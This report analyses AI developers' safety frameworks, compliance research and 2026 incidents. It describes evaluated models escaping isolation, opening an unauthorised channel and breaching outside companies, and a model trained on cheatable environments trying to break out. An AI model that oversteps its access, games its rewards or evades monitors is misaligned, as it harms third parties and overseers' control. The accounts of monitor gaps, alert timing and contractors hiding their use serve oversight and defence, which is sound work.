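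Under the governance rules in version 3.4, staff can file reports anonymously or by name with a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 the officer was the standard recipient, which was awkward if the officer had approved the practice being reported. Anthropic must promptly investigate each report, record its findings and update the board quarterly, including on reports it could not substantiate. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. Anthropic also promises to protect reporters from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns.

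Anthropic promises a reporting channel to "Anthropic staff". That term does not obviously include a rater employed by an outside firm or an engineer at a testing company, although either may be the first to see that a safeguard is missing. The reporter's employer may also fear losing the contract, and Anthropic's promise not to retaliate against its staff does not address that fear.

Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy gives some idea of which failures come to light. Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, changed an evaluation task without updating the policy, left some basic techniques out of its tests, and failed to design one set of tests around a required safety margin. All four shortcomings concern model testing, where the policy set dates and methods that a reviewer could compare with the record. None concerns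 a safeguard missing from a particular place. Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to measure how much the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them among four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, with quotations and reasons. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment in three areas and another in the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

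Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent. The benchmark is designed to be demanding, so the low totals are less informative than the differences between companies and topics.

Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74 per cent for security measures, Microsoft 49, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, Meta 10 and xAI 0. Amazon scored highest because it gave nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards. Because the score is based on precise description, a developer can score well by detailing its main systems while writing nothing about its contractors. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned any process for outside verification that their security measures are sufficient, and each received 25 per cent on that criterion.

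Scores varied even more on how companies check that they follow their own frameworks. For outside audit and review, Anthropic received 75 per cent and OpenAI 50, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each received 10. Anthropic's yearly review covers procedure and explicitly excludes substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a safeguards report without finding out whether the safeguards ran. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

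On encouraging staff to speak up, Anthropic scored 90 per cent, Microsoft and xAI 75, OpenAI 25, and the other eight companies 10 or less. This is where written policies come closest to helping with unknown gaps.

The researchers acknowledge several limits to the study. They assessed documents, not practice, so a careless company with a detailed framework scores higher than a careful one with a short framework. They also checked whether each commitment exists, but not how good the process behind it is. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, which came third overall and received the highest score for outside audit, 90 per cent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons so that readers can check the judgement. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its 34 per cent does not apply to the policy now in force.

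### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which METR quotes, has given these documents legal weight since January 2026. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The phrase "internal or external parties" refers to possible thieves, so it covers a dishonest contractor as a threat but places no duty on the contractor's employer or on a cloud host. The provision also doesn't cover the classifiers on a contractors' platform, which come under the law only through other parts of the developer's framework.

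Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises only "appropriate" protection therefore risks much less than one that promises to apply every safeguard in every vendor environment, which can be fined for missing one. Unless regulators press for detail, the law may encourage companies to write less about their contractors and partners.

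Anthropic covers its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and not designed to meet every regulatory obligation. Breaking a promise in that policy might therefore not violate SB 53 unless the compliance framework contains the same promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) by The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. As in California, the duties fall on the developer, and how far they reach partner companies in practice will depend largely on the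 developer's framework and contracts. The short deadline helps only when the developer knows about the incident, and Anthropic was slow to learn of its models' break-ins in a partner's test environments.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the widest wording on security. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. They also commit to adequate cybersecurity for "their models and their physical infrastructure along the entire model lifecycle", so that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. Unauthorised access covers more than theft of the weights, and a model's lifecycle includes the months in which contractors rate it and outsiders test it. A signatory could read "their physical infrastructure" as excluding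 machines rented from a cloud company, but the commitment separately covers the models, which many developers keep on rented machines for most of the lifecycle.

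## Research teams inside the developer

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that safeguards were missing from some of their own research work, even though a developer should find its research teams easier to hold to a policy than anyone outside the company. It employs those teams, appoints their managers and controls most of the systems they use. Studies of factories and offices help explain such gaps because they examine people who work under the same rules but follow them differently.

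### How supervisors change the rules

Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 manufacturing plants. The questionnaires measured safety climate, employees' shared sense of how much safety matters when it competes with speed or cost. Some questions were about top management, such as whether it acts quickly when someone reports a hazard, and others were about the worker's direct supervisor. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random moments and recorded the share of observed behaviour that was safe, which averaged 66 per cent.

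Groups behaved more safely in plants where workers thought top management took safety seriously. Workers' ratings of top management explained about 5 per cent of the variation in safe behaviour, and adding their ratings of their own supervisor raised this to 19 per cent. Once Zohar and Luria accounted for the supervisor's rating, top management's rating made no detectable difference. Senior managers' priorities therefore seem to reach workers mainly through supervisors. Zohar and Luria's explanation is that supervisors praise or criticise workers every day, while company rewards and penalties, such as an annual review, come late and are uncertain. If a supervisor tells workers to skip a procedure whenever production falls behind, the workers soon learn that the procedure is optional.

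At an AI developer, a research lead may decide whether an experiment can start before its security review is complete. Two teams can read the same policy and reach opposite conclusions about how strictly it applies, depending on what their leads decide.

Groups within a plant differed less from one another when the plant had many specific procedures, and when its workers agreed about top management's priorities. They differed least when both were true. This is weak evidence for detailed, consistent rules. The correlations were −0.24 and −0.19, which could easily arise by chance across 36 plants, although a fuller statistical model gave the same pattern.

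Among the groups whose climate differed most from their company's, 84 per cent scored higher on safety than the company did, even though workers gave supervisors a lower average score than top management. Research teams seem less likely to be stricter than their company. A machine operator who ignores a safety rule may lose a finger, which gives both the operator and the supervisor a reason to be strict. But a researcher who keeps an extra copy of a model's weights saves time, and if someone steals the copy, most of the harm falls on other people.

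### Workarounds and the compliance budget

Supervisors are only part of the explanation, because people also decide for themselves which rules are worth the trouble. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees mainly weighed the costs and benefits of complying that they had experienced or expected. They complied up to a point, then complied less. Beautement and colleagues compare this limit to a budget that an organisation can spend well or badly.

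Suppose an engineer will tolerate three hours of security chores a week, and the policy requires two hours of work to protect model weights and two hours of forms that protect very little. The engineer will skip about an hour of this, and may well skip the more important chores if they are more annoying. Removing the forms would probably do more to protect the weights than another reminder to protect them. Seventeen interviews cannot show how much security work anyone will tolerate, or whether that amount changes from week to week, but they do give a reason to consider a policy's total burden as well as the merit of each rule.

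Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of one multinational company in the United States and Britain. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. Even so, 47 said that following the prescribed procedure slowed their work, and 43 had used unapproved methods when a security measure blocked a task.

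Some of these workarounds would be familiar in a research lab. Twelve people kept local copies of files because the company's remote connection was unreliable. Thirteen described colleagues using one another's accounts because setting up access took so long. One new team member waited about four months for access and received it when he was about to leave. Other employees renamed files to get them past a filter, or copied data to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted it afterwards. Deleting the data was well intentioned, but ordinary deletion often leaves data that someone could recover.

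Kirlappos and colleagues call these home-made arrangements "shadow security", because employees mean them to protect the company and the security staff usually cannot see them. Teams play a large part in creating them. Fifty-seven people said they learned about security by talking with their manager or colleagues, and 29 said managers controlled access to data. Yet the three managers in the study had received no security training, and one prescribed what he or she thought best. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that this can create "micro-cultures", in which each team has its own habits and regards them as normal.

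These employees volunteered after reading a company newsletter, and people with complaints about security may have been more likely to come forward, so the counts do not show how common each workaround is, even in that company. The employees' accounts are better evidence of how workarounds arise. They also suggest that a security team should not take a lack of complaints as a good sign, since eight people said the company had ignored concerns they raised.

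### What surveys of intention leave out

Most research on compliance with security policies relies on questionnaires. In *Seeing the forest and the trees*, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2017) combined 25 studies in a meta-analysis. They sorted 105 factors into 17 categories and estimated how strongly each was associated with compliance.

Employees' attitudes scored highest, at 0.57, followed by personal ethics and beliefs about what other people expect, both at 0.54. Top management's commitment scored 0.47 and the certainty of detection 0.41. The burden of complying scored −0.33, which fits the idea of a compliance budget. The severity of punishment (0.11) and rewards (0.05) hardly mattered. Taken at face value, this suggests that a developer would gain more by making violations easy to detect than by threatening harsher penalties. In 2019 the same three researchers extended the analysis to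 95 papers and concluded that poorly chosen theory hampers much of the field.

The problem is how the studies measured compliance. Twenty-one of the 25 asked people whether they intended to follow the policy, and five asked whether they did (one study asked both). Even the second question yields only a self-report. The choice of question can change the result. Rewards were positively associated with reported compliance (0.19) but negatively associated with intended compliance (−0.27). Most of the 17 categories had too few studies to make this comparison.

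General questions also produced stronger results than specific ones. Beliefs about other people's expectations scored 0.63 in studies of security policy in general but only 0.20 in studies of particular policies, such as those on backups or anti-malware software. A developer that asks its researchers whether they support its security policy may therefore get encouraging answers without learning much about whether they encrypt temporary copies of a model.

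A survey of intentions also cannot detect a safeguard that nobody knows is missing. A researcher who runs an evaluation on a system that the monitors do not cover can truthfully answer "I comply with the policy". Cram and D'Arcy (2023), in *Barking Up the Wrong Tree*, raise related doubts about their own field's favourite measure. They note that employees vary in how well they know their company's policies, that the policies vary in clarity and completeness, and that the link between compliance and an organisation's results is, in their view, ambiguous. Zohar and Luria's factory study is more convincing on this point because observers recorded what workers did. For research teams, the equivalent evidence would come from access logs and system tests.

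### Should each team have its own rules?

If burdensome rules cause workarounds, a developer might do better to fit the rules to each team's work. Kirlappos and colleagues argue for this, and want employees to help design the rules. They also want organisations to check how much effort a security measure takes once it is in place, and to train the managers who pass it on. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees about why they broke security policies, similarly argues against relying on prohibitions and penalties in companies where people must collaborate and show initiative.

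Some AI research teams cannot do their jobs under the standard security rules, such as a team that has to measure how dangerous a model is with its safeguards removed. If official permission takes three weeks and a colleague can share an account in a minute, the developer should expect some people to share accounts. Frequent harmless violations also make an attack harder to notice, because the security team sees unusual behaviour all the time.

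Each separate security configuration is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a developer maintains one for each of its forty research teams, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaving a safeguard off. The chance that at least one team is unprotected is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. If all forty teams share one configuration, the chance is only 2 per cent, but a mistake would expose every team.

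The expected number of unprotected teams is 0.8 in both cases, so tailoring does not create more mistakes on average in this example. But it spreads them out, which helps an attacker who needs only one opening. The security team can test a single configuration thoroughly and fix it once, whereas it would have to test forty configurations separately and repeat the tests after every change. Tailoring also relies on managers to know their team's special rules, and the managers Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed had not been taught even the standard rules.

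The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because some safeguards obstruct research more than others. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests makes some research impossible, so a developer has to let certain teams work without it. A monitor that reads a model's activity and alerts someone doesn't interfere with an experiment until something goes wrong, so researchers have little reason to work around it. It makes sense to tailor blocking safeguards to each team and apply monitoring everywhere. OpenAI had not done this by the summer of 2026.

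### OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models got past the network isolation that was supposed to contain them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

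OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all of its internal evaluations. The table lists four safeguards that were missing from this evaluation and what OpenAI later found each would have done. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and a chain-of-thought monitor is a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI was using it | What OpenAI's later tests found |
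|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests | Standard customer products | They would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe |
| Production instructions and surrounding software | Customer products | They can cut the rate at which models attack out-of-bounds systems more than a hundredfold |
| Automatic review of risky actions by another model | Codex | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
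| Chain-of-thought monitors | Many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents | They would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach |

OpenAI explained in its first disclosure that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off. That makes sense for the classifiers, because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. It is harder to justify for the production instructions, which also change how a model behaves.

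The same reasoning does not justify the missing monitors, because a monitor could have read the models' reasoning without affecting their scores, at least until someone had cause to stop a run. OpenAI's technical report attributes the gap to the company's historical focus on monitoring staff who used models for coding, with less attention to research workloads. IT Brief UK's figure of less than 0.1 per cent unmonitored traffic covered only coding agents, so it excluded these evaluations.

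Having the least protection in this evaluation was also risky, because cybersecurity tests reward a model for getting around obstacles. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some of the models reason for far longer than it allows for customers, and models that worked longer were more likely to probe the limits of their environment.

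### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July. The team that noticed the models' unauthorised communication channel in late May also saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the unauthorised channel or understand its importance.

A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists it among the signals that OpenAI failed to act on. According to the technical report, responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity evaluation and identified the unauthorised channel, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert was accurate, but OpenAI had no rule that this kind of behaviour must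 stop an evaluation.

On 4 July the models' activity knocked out a shared internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Responders closed the routes they had found and removed exposed credentials. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the following day models had reached the internet again. The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI's security staff linked it to the company's own models on 20 July, after another alert.

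The May warning is usually described as a failure of communication between research and security, but information was also lost within the incident response. The people who answered the June alert identified the unauthorised channel eight days before the leaders of the July response failed to recognise it. A researcher who sees a model do something odd may regard it as an interesting result, while a security engineer may regard it as normal test behaviour. Neither has reason to raise an alarm unless someone has decided in advance that the behaviour counts as an incident.

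Some outside practitioners were harsher. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a cybersecurity research firm, quotes the security specialist Jake Williams, who calls OpenAI's conduct "nothing short of negligence". Williams objects that the security team knew the models were attacking a particular service but did not add monitoring to catch further attacks. His complaint looks fair, because the measures OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July are repairs and restrictions. The repairs dealt with routes the models had already used, and the models found others within days.

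### How much earlier the monitors would have helped

OpenAI estimated in August that its then-current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) returned to the question in October. The company replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). That was more than 30 hours before the breach.

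These estimates are probably too favourable as a guide to the next incident, because OpenAI tested its monitors on the same July events it had studied to improve them. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who answered the alert of 27 June let the run continue.

Even a prompt response might not have prevented all the harm. According to the technical report's timeline, the models broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, on 9 July, about 44 hours before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. If the alert would have come only a little more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, it would have been too late for the Modal customer.

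A second incident, in September, is better evidence because OpenAI's engineers could not have prepared the monitors for it. During training, a model exploited a configuration mistake to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. This is only one case, and OpenAI would not know of any that its monitors missed, but this time the monitors were running on the research work where the problem occurred.

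### OpenAI's new requirements

In August OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools during reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on tasks) or evaluations. For its stronger Astra models, the rule covers all use with tools. The main improvement is that the rule depends on what the model can do, so a research team cannot avoid it by calling its work an experiment. Weaker models and work without tools remain exempt, which seems reasonable if OpenAI judges a new model's capability correctly before the model has been fully tested.

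When OpenAI announced the rule, its monitoring did not yet cover everything the rule required. Its technical report that day described the company as still "ramping up" monitoring, with the goal of covering all workloads in which a model has tools. By the end of October, Business Today reported that OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex.

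OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the default was in practice to continue, and the run went on because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. The company is also defining which behaviours require escalation, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart.

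Research teams may still find ways to weaken the 30-minute rule. A team with a deadline has an incentive to decide quickly that an alert is false, and the rule uses "expects" rather than the stronger "requires". OpenAI says it is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond, but this would not help when someone responds promptly and misjudges the alert.

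OpenAI is building a common baseline of security monitoring for all research environments, with stricter controls for high-risk work. It has barred high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, except for a cached service that some workflows need. Other research work can use that service only case by case. This is close to the compromise between uniform and tailored rules, since every team gets the baseline and the additional restrictions depend on risk. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. If the controls still slow work substantially after the memory of the incident fades, the research on workarounds gives good reason to expect teams to look for shortcuts.

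### Anthropic's security drive

In April 2026, Anthropic began a security drive that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards.

Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its previous work. This handles the compliance budget problem quite well. Security normally competes with a team's main job, but Anthropic made it the main job for a while, so nobody had to fit the repairs around a product launch. Teams that wanted to resume their own projects also had a reason to finish the repairs properly. Most teams had met their criteria by early summer.

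Several of the changes replaced individual judgement with defaults. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone allowed it, and required internal services to verify one another's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations and shared services. Defaults like these narrow the differences between teams, because busy or careless teams, which would otherwise be the most exposed, are protected without having to act.

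Exit criteria show only that a team met a standard at one point in time, and a new project a few months later may bring back the old problems. They also apply only to the systems that someone thought to include. Anthropic's drive left out evaluations and did not uncover the January incident in a partner's test environment.

### The freeze on training environments

Anthropic's other large intervention that spring concerned the tasks its models train on. A reinforcement learning environment consists of a task, the tools for doing it and a program that scores the result. If the scoring has a loophole, the model earns rewards for cheating and may learn to cheat elsewhere. Many teams across the company build these environments, so Anthropic needs a single quality standard for them.

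By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and staff could not fix problems as fast as new ones arrived. Anthropic also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking from the monitors that read that reasoning. Anthropic traced the fault to several software misconfigurations.

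In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems that included broken tasks, misconfiguration and scoring loopholes, and reinstated them only after repairs. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run, and all environments must now conform to an agreed specification.

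A rate above 10 per cent is high for a company that had been reviewing environments automatically for several model generations. Anthropic rebuilt the review process at the same time, so the rate may partly reflect stricter review and does not show that a tenth of environments had been doing damage. Still, it shows how much a routine check can miss when new work keeps arriving. The freeze allowed a full review of the environments, which is difficult while teams are still changing them.

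Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags from its monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic does not describe the reviewers' reasons, but anyone clearing a long queue of alerts, many of them mistaken, will be tempted to dismiss the doubtful ones. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissal and expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise. The owners know their environments best, but they also gain the most when a flag is dismissed, so it would be safer for them to supply evidence and for someone else to make the decision.

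Anthropic tested how much such flaws could matter by training a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked systems it had no permission to touch. Anthropic's production models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment shows that training on a concentrated set of faulty environments can seriously harm a model's behaviour, but not what happens when a few environments with dismissed flags are mixed with many more sound ones, which is the situation Anthropic's reviewers created.

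After the July incidents, Anthropic again paused its riskier training environments, this time for several weeks. It told Axios that it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It also briefly stopped its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026) quotes a November post in which Anthropic says it had also temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

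Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection than the company intends. These controls suit a researcher who starts an agent from an old script without realising that the script bypasses a safeguard. To stop researchers from bypassing safeguards on purpose because the approved route is too slow, Anthropic would also have to make that route faster.

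## Contractors who rate and train models

Anthropic could tell its own teams to stop other work until they had fixed their security. It has less control over the people who rate its models' answers, because outside data companies recruit and vet them. About 50,000 of these people used Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026.

### How people train a model

After its first stage of training, a model can continue a piece of text but follows instructions badly. To help correct this, contractors write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. They also type requests, read two or more answers to each and choose the best. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and repeats the process with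 the improved version.

Some contractors do red-teaming, which means trying to get harmful answers out of a model so that the developer can correct them. A red-teamer's job may include asking how to make a weapon.

These tasks require different amounts of access. Someone who scores a fixed list of answers only needs to see the text, while someone who writes requests needs a working model, sometimes one that customers cannot yet use. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of Anthropic's contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. They could therefore ask it almost anything a customer could.

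Contractors rate and train models in a vendor environment so that they stay out of the developer's network. If someone steals a contractor's password, the thief can talk to the model but cannot copy its weights or read the company's code. But contractors' requests do not pass through the interface that customers use, so the developer has to install the misuse safeguards on a second path and keep the two sets consistent.

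### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that the company first released models with blocking biological classifiers in May 2025 but did not run those classifiers on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, or roughly 400,000 a day. An overall coverage figure could have stayed high throughout, because the classifiers did run on customers' traffic.

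Contractors' traffic carried a flag, a label that determines how the software handles a request. This flag was meant only for internal use, and it switched off blocking. It may have been applied to contractors because they shared infrastructure with Anthropic's own teams. As a result, the software treated 50,000 people as insiders although Anthropic had not vetted them.

Blocking and logging depended on the same setting, so both protections failed together. If the flag had stopped only the blocking, Anthropic's reviewers would still have received alerts and might have noticed the problem within days.

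The vetting was weak too. Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out even people seeking help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. According to The Next Web, a footnote adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would also have given the person an excuse to ask dangerous questions.

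Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed exemptions from the classifiers only where other controls gave equivalent assurance. Contractors' traffic would hardly have qualified, since the vetting was poor and nobody was receiving the alerts. But the rule applied only when someone decided to make an exception, and here a software label removed the classifiers without anyone checking whether other controls were equivalent.

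Red-teamers were well placed to notice the problem because they spent months asking dangerous questions to models that should have had a filter, and the filter never triggered. Contractors who don't know there should be a filter have no reason to report its absence, so a developer that wants such reports has to tell them which safeguards to expect.

### What the later review could find

The classifiers had left no alerts, so Anthropic had to review the raw conversations. It used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the messages people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. According to rud.is, the review depended on which transcripts Anthropic had retained.

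Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations covered material with both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack.

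The review is good evidence that contractors were not openly asking for weapons in large numbers, since staff could read every flagged conversation that had no obvious explanation. It is weaker evidence about hostile people taking red-teaming jobs, the route that Anthropic thought would have worked. Such a person's questions would be among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read 30, or about 8 per cent. If ten of the 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten more than 40 per cent of the time. Staff who did read one of the ten would have had trouble telling a hostile red-teamer from a diligent one, because both ask for the same things. A company of Anthropic's size could have read all 378 with modest effort, but to tell the two apart, staff would also have needed to compare each transcript with the task the contractor had been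 given.

Anthropic's reassurance also relies on most of the conversations having been short. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic reasons that someone needs sustained, repeated interaction over weeks to get meaningful help with a biological weapon. This is plausible, but the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges with the models, and one person could spread a long project over many short conversations. Anthropic would need to add up each person's requests to rule that out.

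thezvi disputes the premise as well. In his view, someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck on one or two particular steps, and a single good answer could get them past one. On that view, short conversations offer less comfort. Neither position has much direct evidence behind it, since nobody can run the real experiment.

Anthropic is probably right that the gap did no harm, though more because very few people want to make a biological weapon than because of what the review found. If one person in 100,000 wanted to, a random group of 50,000 would probably contain none. Contractors are not a random group, because a determined person could apply for the work, but that person would first have had to learn or guess that this route was open.

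Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly checked the review. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of Risk Reports, but the Trust had not used that power for the August report.

### Why Anthropic lowered its confidence

Anthropic had found no clear case of misuse when it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". The original estimate was based on the false assumption that the classifiers protected every important route to the models. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It made that change because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of anything involving contractors.

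Simple arithmetic supports Anthropic's view that other gaps of this kind are now more likely. If a company's routine checks have a 50 per cent chance of finding a given gap each month, the gap would survive eleven months in about one case in 2,000. If the monthly chance is 10 per cent, it would survive that long in about 31 per cent of cases. A gap that lasts eleven months is therefore strong evidence that the checks were weak, and weak checks are likely to have missed other gaps.

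The discovery also matters for how developers test their classifiers, since much of that effort goes into jailbreaks. thezvi says that if someone told him they had bypassed Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route that had no classifier.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Contractors were also involved when people Anthropic had not approved used Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

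Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor. The August Risk Report describes what is probably the same incident, since it also involved contractors and left Mythos Preview exposed for about two weeks in April. The two accounts differ on how people got in.

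| | Anthropic's account | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained access | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors | A small group in a private forum, including one contractor |
| How | A flaw in a data-collection platform gave them an access key | The contractor's access, plus a guess at where the model was |
| How long | Several weeks, with Mythos Preview available for about two | From 7 April, and still continuing when Bloomberg reported it on 21 April |
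| What they did | Used models outside their assigned work | Simple tasks, such as making websites |

Anthropic learned of its incident from an outside tip, then contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Before the tip, the contractors had held the key for weeks, and Anthropic's own monitoring had not raised the alarm.

Tom's Hardware reports that the forum group kept to harmless tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. If so, a monitor that looked only for dangerous content would have missed them. Anthropic would have been more likely to catch them by checking whether each account using Mythos Preview belonged to someone whose work required it, because that check does not depend on what the user types.

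The separate environment limited the damage. Nobody took model weights or customer data, and Anthropic said it had no evidence of effects beyond the vendor environment (The Next Web, April 2026). Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, records that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other access-control concerns.

The misuse safeguards were weaker, because Mythos Preview ran on this route without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. thezvi agrees that a weapons project is unlikely, but worries more about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. According to rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that takes roughly 10,000 transcripts or more. A program using the stolen key could have collected that many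 in two weeks at about 700 a day. There is no sign that anyone did, and websites made in a chat window would be poor material for distillation.

The Glasswing list was the written rule on which organisations could use the model. It controlled customers' access, but contractors reached the model through an environment where the key opened more models than their tasks required. Limiting each key to the model its holder was working on would have enforced the list even after the platform's flaw exposed the key.

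### What data companies know

The forum group could guess where to find Mythos Preview because it knew how Anthropic had named and placed earlier models. Fortune reports that this knowledge came from hackers who had broken into Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI models.

According to Kyars (2026), a blogger citing the news site Cybernews, Mercor confirmed that an attack on LiteLLM, a software package for connecting programs to AI models, had affected it. The attackers claimed to have terabytes of source code and databases, along with data about Mercor's private network. Attackers who hope to sell stolen data have reason to exaggerate how much they took, so their figure is unreliable without confirmation.

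Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* lists passport scans, facial data, internal messages and login credentials among the exposed material. The site's reliability is unclear, and its list may repeat the attackers' claims. The site also notes that Mercor worked for several leading AI developers. A single theft there could expose working habits at several competitors, even if none of them had made a mistake.

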